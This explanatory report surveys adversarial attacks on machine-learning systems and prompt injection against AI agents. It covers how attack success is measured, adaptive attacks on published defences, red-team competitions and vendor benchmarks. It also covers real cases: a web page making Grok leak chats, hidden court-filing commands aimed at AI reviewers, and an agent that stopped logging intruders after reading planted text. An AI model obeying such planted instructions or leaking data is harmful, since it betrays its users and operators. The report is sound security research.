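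### Searching through words

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. The same difficulty arises with the filters Lowd and Meek studied, which treat each word as either present or absent. An attacker who follows a gradient for text must eventually choose an actual token, which may not have the effect expected from the gradient. Nasr and colleagues found current gradient attacks on language models unreliable. They cite one that needs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find only 20 tokens. They generally recommend searching over text directly, with people or another language model revising each attempt based on its result.

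Researchers also have no agreed measure of a small change to a text. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can leave it intact. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment that illustrates the problem. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They then retrained the model on each collection and tested it with three attacks not used in the retraining.

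The larger collection of attacks gave weaker protection. In the worst of the three tests, attackers hijacked the model trained on it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller collection. Both tools checked for variety, but only by measuring differences in wording. One tool's developers had reported that it met its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers therefore suspect that the larger collection was mostly rewordings of a few attacks. Forty tasks are a small sample, but three of the four comparisons showed the same pattern.

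Attacks on images can be penalized for their distance from the original input, but an attacker on a text model often has no original to stay close to, so the penalty has to measure something else. Planted text has to fit the space the attacker controls, and it may have to escape a reader's notice. Nasr and colleagues held a contest that penalized length, in which a successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens the participant had used.

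### Deciding whether an attack worked

Dziemian and colleagues used two judges in most of their scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included concealment, because an attack is more dangerous if the user doesn't notice it. To pass, the answer had to score above 7 on every criterion. The researchers based this threshold on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on their own data.

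Adding the second judge nearly halved the measured success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those answers also met the criteria for the text, so the success rate was 8.5%.

What counts as an attempt matters even more. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate is 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues report rates per attempt.

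Automated judges also make mistakes, and an automated attacker can learn to exploit those mistakes. Nasr and colleagues saw a search earn high scores with repetitive text that was no evidence of how well the defence worked, so they checked all their reported attacks by hand. In their contest, the automatic check sometimes failed, and people ruled on appeals.

### What repeated attempts achieve

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

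1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Even if a model resists 99.5% of attempts (p = 0.5%), an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Measured results rise more slowly than this formula predicts. The table compares the measured results for four versions of Anthropic's Claude with the formula's predictions, which are in the last column and are calculated from the rate for one attempt. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the other two from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

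| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 63.0% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, prompt injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |

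The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had a 7.5% chance of success in 63 out of 100 scenarios and no chance in the other 37, the average success rate for one attempt would be 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. The attacker would succeed in about 34 scenarios after ten attempts per scenario, and in about 63 after 100. These numbers almost match the measured ones. Other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios could also fit the three measurements, so the true share of immune scenarios is unknown.

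A single average success rate can mislead an operator, because it overstates what persistence achieves against a system that is immune and understates the risk to one that isn't. But correlation between attempts doesn't change the expected number of successes. If 10,000 planted messages succeeded at the same 0.2% rate as the benchmark's attacks on Opus 5, about 20 would succeed on average.

People also learn between attempts. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. For several models they rose faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a working approach and reused it. This doesn't contradict the flattening in the table, because the competition counted every success, including many in the same scenario, while the table gives the chance of at least one.

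Randomness also makes a single success weak evidence that an attack is reliable. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For eight of them, the researchers used AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for agents, to compare a single fixed attack text with an automated search of up to 800 queries per scenario. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

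The table shows part of the results. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. PIGuard is a detector. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
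| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether a defence helped that model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, though, because the search also had far more attempts. For MELON, the researchers did measure how much knowing about the defence helps the attacker. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without this knowledge and 95% with it.

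Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting, such as Spotlighting, add no robustness. Their figures for Gemini support this, but on GPT-5 Mini the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. The drop may be partly due to chance, since their results varied a lot between runs of the search.

Two of the 12 defences targeted jailbreaks. Attacks on them succeeded 98% and 100% of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A language model proposed these attacks and learned from the target's responses.

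More than 500 people took part in the contest, and together they beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. By the strict standard that a defense fails if anyone gets through, MELON failed, but in one task it cut the success rate per submission from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on.

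The experiment that Help Net Security describes shows a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. The same researchers trained agents with their own system, PIPETTE, which rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had picked as weak spots. Most of the rates that Nasr and colleagues measured were much higher, but they tested different models and tasks and gave their search a larger budget.

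### Public competitions

With support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several model developers, Gray Swan has run two large competitions in which the public attacked agents in simulated settings. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report on the first in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, and Dziemian and colleagues report on the second.

| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
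|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attacker | user or third party | third party |
| What counted as success | breaking a stated policy | usually a harmful action that the final answer conceals |
| Who judged | AI systems, with human experts on appeal | a program, a language model or both |

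In the first competition, held in March and April 2025, every model broke its policy at least once in every type of scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own targets, and the two kinds of attack covered different mixes of scenarios, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The difference is consistent with the weakness that Vassilev and colleagues describe, since an agent has to read outside data to do its job.

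These rates are also much higher than 3.4%, the share of all attempts that succeeded. Zou and colleagues divided by the number of user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts.

They then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one query per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, they succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models. An attacker with a collection of proven attacks therefore needs far fewer attempts than one starting from nothing.

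In the second competition, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, and attacks on Gemini succeeded in all 37. These rates can't be compared directly with the previous year's 27.1%, because the second competition divided successes by attempts and usually required concealment. However, its rules helped attackers by letting them see the conversation so far and telling them exactly which command to trigger. A real attacker would often have to guess the command.

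More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a test of scientific knowledge was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most robust model, transferred best. The 44 collected attacks of this kind succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues crafted pictures on a single image network, other networks rarely gave them the chosen label. Text attacks probably transfer better because planted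 instructions are written in ordinary language, which every model has learned to follow, whereas a crafted picture depends on details of the networks' decision boundaries.

Whether two attacks count as "nearly identical" again depends on a chosen cut-off. Both teams used the same model to compute the similarity of two texts, but Zou and colleagues grouped attacks with a similarity above 0.9, while Dziemian and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.8.

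Competition results differ on whether it is easier to make a model act or disclose information. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a September 2025 contest with 217 active players, in which success was higher on tasks that required manipulating the output (about 82.5%) than on those that required extracting data (about 74.6%). Zou and colleagues found the opposite for direct attacks, with success rates of 7.8% for breaches of confidentiality and 4.2% for forbidden actions. The two sets of figures measure different things, because Bozdemir and colleagues counted solved challenges, in which a player could keep trying.

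### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic publishes attack success rates by type of task and number of attempts, and they vary widely even for a single model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, additional safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 78.6%, the figure in the earlier table, to 57.1%.

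Opus 4.8, released three months later, resisted attacks less well in coding. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, and in 2.09% with safeguards. The comparison with the earlier model doesn't show whether the model had become weaker or the test harder.

Opus 5 has the lowest figures in the earlier table. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, says the benchmark behind them has 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks and was developed with Gray Swan and British and American government institutes. The benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. Because the attacks are fixed, the 2.0% figure measures resistance to known attacks and could rise if attackers adapt to the new model.

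Anthropic ran the same test on competitors' models. According to figures quoted in Schneier on Security, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in this ranking, but Dziemian and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Meta, also found that Claude models resisted injection best among an earlier generation of models.

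The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios testing agents that use a web browser. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations such an agent meets, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of all situations, at 95% confidence. The article also reports that OpenAI said the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

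Later Claude models kept or extended these gains. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reports an improvement for the cheaper Haiku 5.5. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In coding and computer-use tests without the safeguards Anthropic adds in normal service, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests from users less often than any other model tested. A model that resists instructions planted by a third party may therefore still comply with a harmful request from its own user.

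## Which systems in use have been attacked this way?

Attackers have sent crafted inputs to spam filters, antivirus software, driver-assistance systems, identity checks and AI assistants. Spammers were adding harmless words to their advertisements in the mid-2000s. Of eight later cases, four were demonstrations by researchers and three were attacks by people seeking gain. In the eighth, a cloud company sent the inputs and said it was trying to prevent abuse.

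### Malware and spam filters

Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network to classify program files as malicious or benign. In 2019, researchers at the Australian security firm Skylight analysed the product to find out what made a file look harmless, so that they could get malicious files labelled benign. SecurityWeek reports that the software seemed to give special treatment to files associated with a certain video game, and that the researchers exploited this by adding text from the game to malware.

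This was a successful research demonstration. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, gives a reported success rate of about 85% on the malicious files tested. Cylance found a rate of 50% in its own tests. In both cases, an attacker didn't have to rewrite the malware.

Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July 2019, the day Skylight published it, and released a patch three days later. The company added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It said the flaw was fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center doubted this, because the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for similar attacks. Skylight's report, which is on file in the AI Incident Database, says the home edition was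 still vulnerable when the report was written and that the researchers couldn't verify the fix to the business edition.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, calls the Cylance attack a rediscovery of the good-word attack on spam filters. It also describes a 2019 demonstration against the mail filter of the security company Proofpoint. Proofpoint's product wrote metadata into the e-mails it processed, and researchers working from outside used this metadata to train a surrogate model. They then used the surrogate to craft messages that got past the deployed filter.

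The researchers reported the weakness to Proofpoint. Raff and colleagues cite the company's response and rate the risk as low because the attack evaded only one part of a larger detection system. That assessment relies on the vendor's description of its own product, but a message that evades one model may still fail to reach an inbox.

### Driver assistance and face recognition

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two demonstration attacks on Tesla's driver-assistance system. The lab had much more access than a passer-by would. According to the abstract of the lab's technical paper, which Schneier quotes in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the researchers had full control of the Autopilot computer and used an optimization algorithm to generate their adversarial examples.

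Researchers made a Tesla switch on its wipers when there was no rain by showing an image on a television in front of the windscreen. They also placed stickers on the road that made the car misjudge its lane and move into the one for oncoming traffic. Tesla replied that drivers would never meet the first situation and could override Autopilot in the second by steering or braking. It did not mention a fix for either. Overriding Autopilot also requires an attentive driver, and an attacker who has already worked out the sticker pattern needs access only to the road.

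Criminals attacked a Chinese tax office that used face recognition to validate invoices for payment. They posed as other people, using stolen photographs and deepfakes (synthetic video of a person's face) that imitated the responses of someone in front of the camera. The system accepted the false identities, and the criminals obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues classify this as a black-box attack. They don't record the office's response, but argue that in-person registration or a second form of identification would have greatly reduced the risk.

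Unlike most adversarial examples, a deepfake works by closely resembling the right face. The recogniser may be working as trained, and the mistake is to treat a matching face as proof that its owner is present. The tax fraud is still an exploratory attack on integrity.

Later evidence about this kind of fraud comes partly from vendors. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that a team at the biometrics firm iProov used widely available software to pass identity checks on mobile phones in a test environment. This shows that the method can work, but not how many criminals use it.

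### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a company's website to collect passwords or card details. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses evidence from a security company whose commercial detector judges pages by their appearance. The phishers were acting for gain and wanted the detector to treat their pages as legitimate. Outsiders may get no usable feedback from such a system.

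In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so the company's experts had to check them by hand. Most looked unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the others and tried to infer how the phishers had disguised them.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the results for 100 pages. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages combined several. Phishers have used such methods for decades, and none requires knowledge of the model.

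Yuan and colleagues say the pages bypassed the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues more cautiously describe the larger group as pages close to the decision boundary that needed manual review. The model failed to classify these pages clearly, but a human expert may still have caught them.

A phishing page must fool people as well as the detector. Yuan and colleagues showed 235 people legitimate and ordinary phishing pages, and another 235 people a mixture that included pages altered to evade detection. Participants spotted the real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages. A phisher who blurs a logo to confuse the detector may therefore lose some victims.

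Altering a phishing page to evade a detector doesn't always make it easier for people to spot. The researchers also made four kinds of alteration themselves to evade a detector they had built. Three fooled people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did, but the fourth, adding typing errors, was easier to notice. Participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people browsing normally would probably miss more of the pages.

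### Assistants and agents

In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* reported a research demonstration against xAI's assistant, Grok. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security firm Adversa, controlled only a web page that a user might ask Grok to summarise. He used it to make Grok send him the user's chats and other personal information. The operator had known about the weakness since June, but Grok was still leaking data at the time of the report.

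In 2025, researchers disclosed an earlier flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. According to *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026), a single e-mail could make the assistant leak sensitive data even if the user never opened the message. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, but SC Media reports that another demonstration, in the same week as the one against Grok, made Copilot disclose a password.

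Smith, a lawyer, also describes two attempts to gain an advantage in court by people who could put text into a filing but couldn't see how any AI system would answer. In Brazil, lawyers inserted a command telling an AI system to contest their petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. The court's system flagged and blocked the command. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid text that told any AI reviewer to agree with him and treat an earlier ruling as a mistake. He lost his electronic filing privileges after the text was discovered.

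The Connecticut court said it didn't use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had no model to influence. Smith points out that the opposing party's lawyers are more likely than a judge to run a filing through an AI tool. Both attempts failed, and they are known because somebody noticed the text. A successful attempt would have been much less likely to become known.

In the eighth case, an operator sent the injected text instead of receiving it. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud business sent AI agents prompts asking them to disclose confidential information, including local data and their operating instructions. The company described this as part of its measures against abuse and says it will stop. Sending the prompts doesn't establish that any agent complied, but it shows that criminals and researchers aren't the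 only ones who use prompt injection.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

At a seminar on machine-learning security in July 2022, participants from industry kept telling researchers that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues set out to test this. They claim that attackers usually rely on simple tactics and that security teams therefore have little reason to prioritize defences against gradient attacks.

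A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or a gradient computation. The phishing pages studied supported this finding, since the tricks evident in them were old and took little effort.

They also cite Facebook's spam detector as evidence of what an attacker faces in practice. It has four layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The result depends on several layers and doesn't come back immediately, so a spammer can't easily run the query-based searches that work on a model in a lab.

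Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Among the leading teams, the winner submitted last and the third-placed team first, so saving queries may have taken a lot of working time. Researchers rarely measure that effort. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

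The eight cases fit the claim.

| Case | Attacker | How the attacker found the input |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance | researchers | analysed the product |
| Proofpoint | researchers | trained a surrogate model |
| Tesla | researchers | ran an optimization algorithm |
| Chinese tax office | criminals | imitated real people |
| Phishing detector | criminals | apparently used familiar visual tricks |
| Grok | researcher | planted instructions on a web page |
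| Court filings | litigants or their lawyers | wrote instructions into a document |
| AI agents | Alibaba Cloud | wrote requests for data |

Researchers carried out both attacks that involved optimization or a surrogate model. None of the attackers who sought gain is known to have used either technique. The criminals in the tax office case used AI to produce deepfakes, but Raff and colleagues don't report that the criminals searched for a weakness in the recogniser.

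The evidence that simple attacks work is much stronger than the evidence that gradient attacks don't happen. The phishing data came from one company in one month and included only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so the experts might never have seen a carefully optimized page that the detector confidently accepted. For the pages they saw, the researchers had to guess the method from the result, and only the phisher could confirm it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this and write that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

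Later papers sometimes repeat the claim without adding new cases. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence but adds reasons to expect few gradient attacks in that field. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients, operators don't design these systems to answer outsiders' queries, and many features of network traffic depend on one another. These reasons apply less well to a product that anyone can install and take apart, as Skylight did with Cylance's.

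### Automation without gradients

An automated search doesn't need gradients, as Square Attack showed for images. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a similar search against a malware detector, with random changes in place of the gradient step. Attackers who don't compute gradients may therefore still be optimizing their inputs.

The difference matters more with language models. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on them unreliable, but automated searches that revise ordinary text broke most of the defences they tested. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who argued that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common mark, rather than optimization. The automated searches reduce that expense because a language model can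 write thousands of variations, although many may be rewordings of the same attack.

Public evidence from 2026 shows real prompt injections but doesn't establish that attackers have automated the search for them. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* reports an account from Adrien Merveille, technical director of the security firm Check Point in France. In his account, a company had assigned AI agents to look for attacks in its security logs. Intruders planted an instruction in the data that the agents read, and an agent stopped recording the intruders' activity. It later received a message to resume recording. If the account is accurate, the attack succeeded and had a clear malicious purpose, but the account doesn't name the company and comes from a firm that sells security products.

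Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found planted instructions in its monitoring data, including the first attempt it had observed to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* dates the findings to March 2026 and reports that the team documented 22 techniques for building such instructions. The number of techniques shows that attackers are experimenting, but not how many attacks succeeded or whether attackers used software to help write the instructions.

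The narrow claim about gradients has therefore held up so far. It is less reassuring than it was in 2022, because an attacker can now use a language model to search for a better input when a handwritten instruction isn't enough. Whether many will do so depends on how often simple instructions stop working.

### What incident records can show

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes case studies in ATLAS, its public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. A case study can show that an attack worked against a particular product and describe the steps, but the number of case studies doesn't measure how often attacks occur.

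The *Case Studies Page* of the list that preceded ATLAS explains that its editors chose cases to cover a range of attacks, attackers, types of machine learning and uses. This makes the list more useful for learning what can go wrong, but less representative of the problems that usually occur.

The catalogue also includes both demonstrations and crimes. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS record, labels the Cylance case an "exercise". PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* uses the same label for an attack by MITRE's own team on a commercial face-identification service.

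Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. They checked whether each had taken place outside academia and with malicious intent, and found that many had not. The tax fraud is the only one in which criminals clearly took money. However, they excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone. If Apruzzese and colleagues are right about real attackers, that rule excludes many of the attacks one would most expect to find.

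Adding up entries from several databases would introduce another error, because the same case can be counted more than once. The Cylance case, a single demonstration, appears in ATLAS, in the AI Incident Database and in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities that refers back to the ATLAS record.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense reports that recent changes made it easier for outsiders to submit case studies to the catalogue, so an increase in records after 2026 could reflect more attacks, more submissions or both. Cunningham (2026) reports that the same project added a filter for the maturity of techniques. This may help readers separate established methods from speculative ones, but the catalogue still lacks incidents that nobody reported.

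To estimate a frequency, one would need the number of attacks and the number of inputs that the systems received:

share of inputs that are attacks = attacks ÷ all inputs.

Incident databases contain an unknown part of the first number and nothing about the second. The missing share matters because it affects whether a defence is worth its cost. Raff and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a normal model and a robust one that makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If every error costs the same, every attack on the normal model succeeds and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even when

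loss of accuracy = accuracy of the normal model × share of inputs that are attacks.

If a normal model has 95% accuracy and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, a robust model needs an accuracy of at least 94.05% to be the better choice, which allows a loss of 0.95 percentage points. If attacks make up only 0.1% of inputs, the acceptable loss falls to 0.095 points. An operator who doesn't know the share of attacks to within a factor of ten can't use this comparison to tell which model is better. Attacks that do more damage, such as those on a system that approves payments, would justify a larger loss of accuracy.

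Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that prompt injection again ranked first on the list of risks to language-model applications published by OWASP, a software security foundation. The headline indicates that it ranked first without a large number of known incidents, so the ranking doesn't show which systems have been attacked.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari (2026) studied instructions planted on websites and concluded that they are already part of the web. In tests, smaller models followed these instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and less often when the input preserved the page's structure. Estimating the rate of harm would also require knowing how many agents visit those pages and what they have permission to do.

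## What can the operator do, and how well does each defence hold?

An operator can change the model, the answers it returns, the access users have to it, or the system around it. For the spam filter that flags a message when 3a + b − 2c exceeds 4, the operator could retrain it to rely less on words that a spammer can add freely, stop telling senders the score, suspend accounts that send long runs of similar messages, or disable suspicious links in delivered mail. Only retraining moves the decision boundary, while the other measures slow the search for a crafted input or reduce the harm when one succeeds.

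### Training against the attack

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

minimize over θ: the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of loss(hθ(x + δ), *y*) ].

The inner maximum finds the change δ that raises the loss most, which is the attacker's goal. The developer then chooses parameters θ that keep this worst loss low, which is the outer minimum. In practice, for each batch of training images, the developer alters every image with several steps of projected gradient descent, then adjusts the parameters so that the network classifies the altered images correctly.

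Suppose a simpler spam filter, of the kind such training favours, flags a message when 3a exceeds 4. The advertisement (2, 1, 0) is 3 points over the original filter's threshold and 2 points over this one's. Changing every feature by 0.5 gets it past the original filter, but getting it past the simpler one takes a change of 0.67, and adding colleague words no longer helps the attacker. However, the simpler filter also flags a colleague's message with the features (2, 0, 2), which the original scores at 2 and accepts.

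RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests published defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The set includes Square Attack and two versions of projected gradient descent. The table shows some of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 results as of April 2026, with the attacker allowed to change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The last column gives the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

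| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| A robust and an ordinary network combined | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Highest-ranked network, adversarially trained | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Adversarial training has clearly improved, but an attacker can still fool the highest-ranked network on about a fifth of the images it otherwise gets right. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained that network on 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. With the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

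More computing alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from the results of many smaller networks that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. In a small study, people also gave the original label for only about 90% of the attacked images, because the attack had changed some pictures so much that the label no longer fitted. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from the benchmark, which still scores these pictures by their original labels.

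Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate a similar network would be without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for the 186 robust models on RobustBench. The averages in the table include weak models from as early as 2018.

| Images and permitted change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Points lost compared with a similar undefended network |
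|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |

For about half of the models, Bunzel had no published figure for the same design and used one for a related design. When only exact matches are counted, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points. The paper also compares robust models with the best undefended model of any design and finds average losses of up to 29.5 points, but those losses include the advantages of a better network as well as the accuracy lost to the defence.

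These figures make the earlier break-even comparison more exact, because they include the attacks that still fool the robust model. On the same assumptions, the two models break even when

share of inputs that are attacks = points lost ÷ (points lost + accuracy under attack).

An operator using the average ImageNet model is usually better off keeping the ordinary version if they expect attacks to make up less than about 15% of all inputs, which is 8.5 ÷ (8.5 + 46.7). For the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 network, which is 1.1 points less accurate than the undefended network on the leaderboard, the threshold is about 1.5%. That 1.5% is probably too low, because the undefended network is much smaller and a larger one might be more accurate.

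A network trained against one kind of change may still be weak against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which robustness to the worst attack was below random guessing.

### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack on a defended model can fail because the attacker's search missed an adversarial example that was close by. One common cause is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient useless for the search without moving the decision boundary much.

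Suppose a defence rounds a pixel value u to 0 or 1, and the network then outputs "cat" if 4 · round(u) exceeds 1. At u = 0.45, a tiny change leaves the rounded value at 0, so the slope is 0 and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can use the slope of 4u instead. That slope is positive, so the attacker raises u, and the output becomes "cat" once u passes 0.5, only 0.05 away. Rounding does help when the values lie far from 0.5, as in MNIST.

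In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on misleading gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of their methods was to replace a step that has no useful slope with a smooth approximation, as in the rounding example.

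AutoAttack was a response to the weak tests that such defences had passed. *Auto-ART* reports that AutoAttack's developers used it to retest more than 50 defended models and found that most of the original papers had overestimated robustness by more than ten percentage points. But AutoAttack is a fixed test, and RobustBench lists several cases in which attacks adapted to a particular defence did better.

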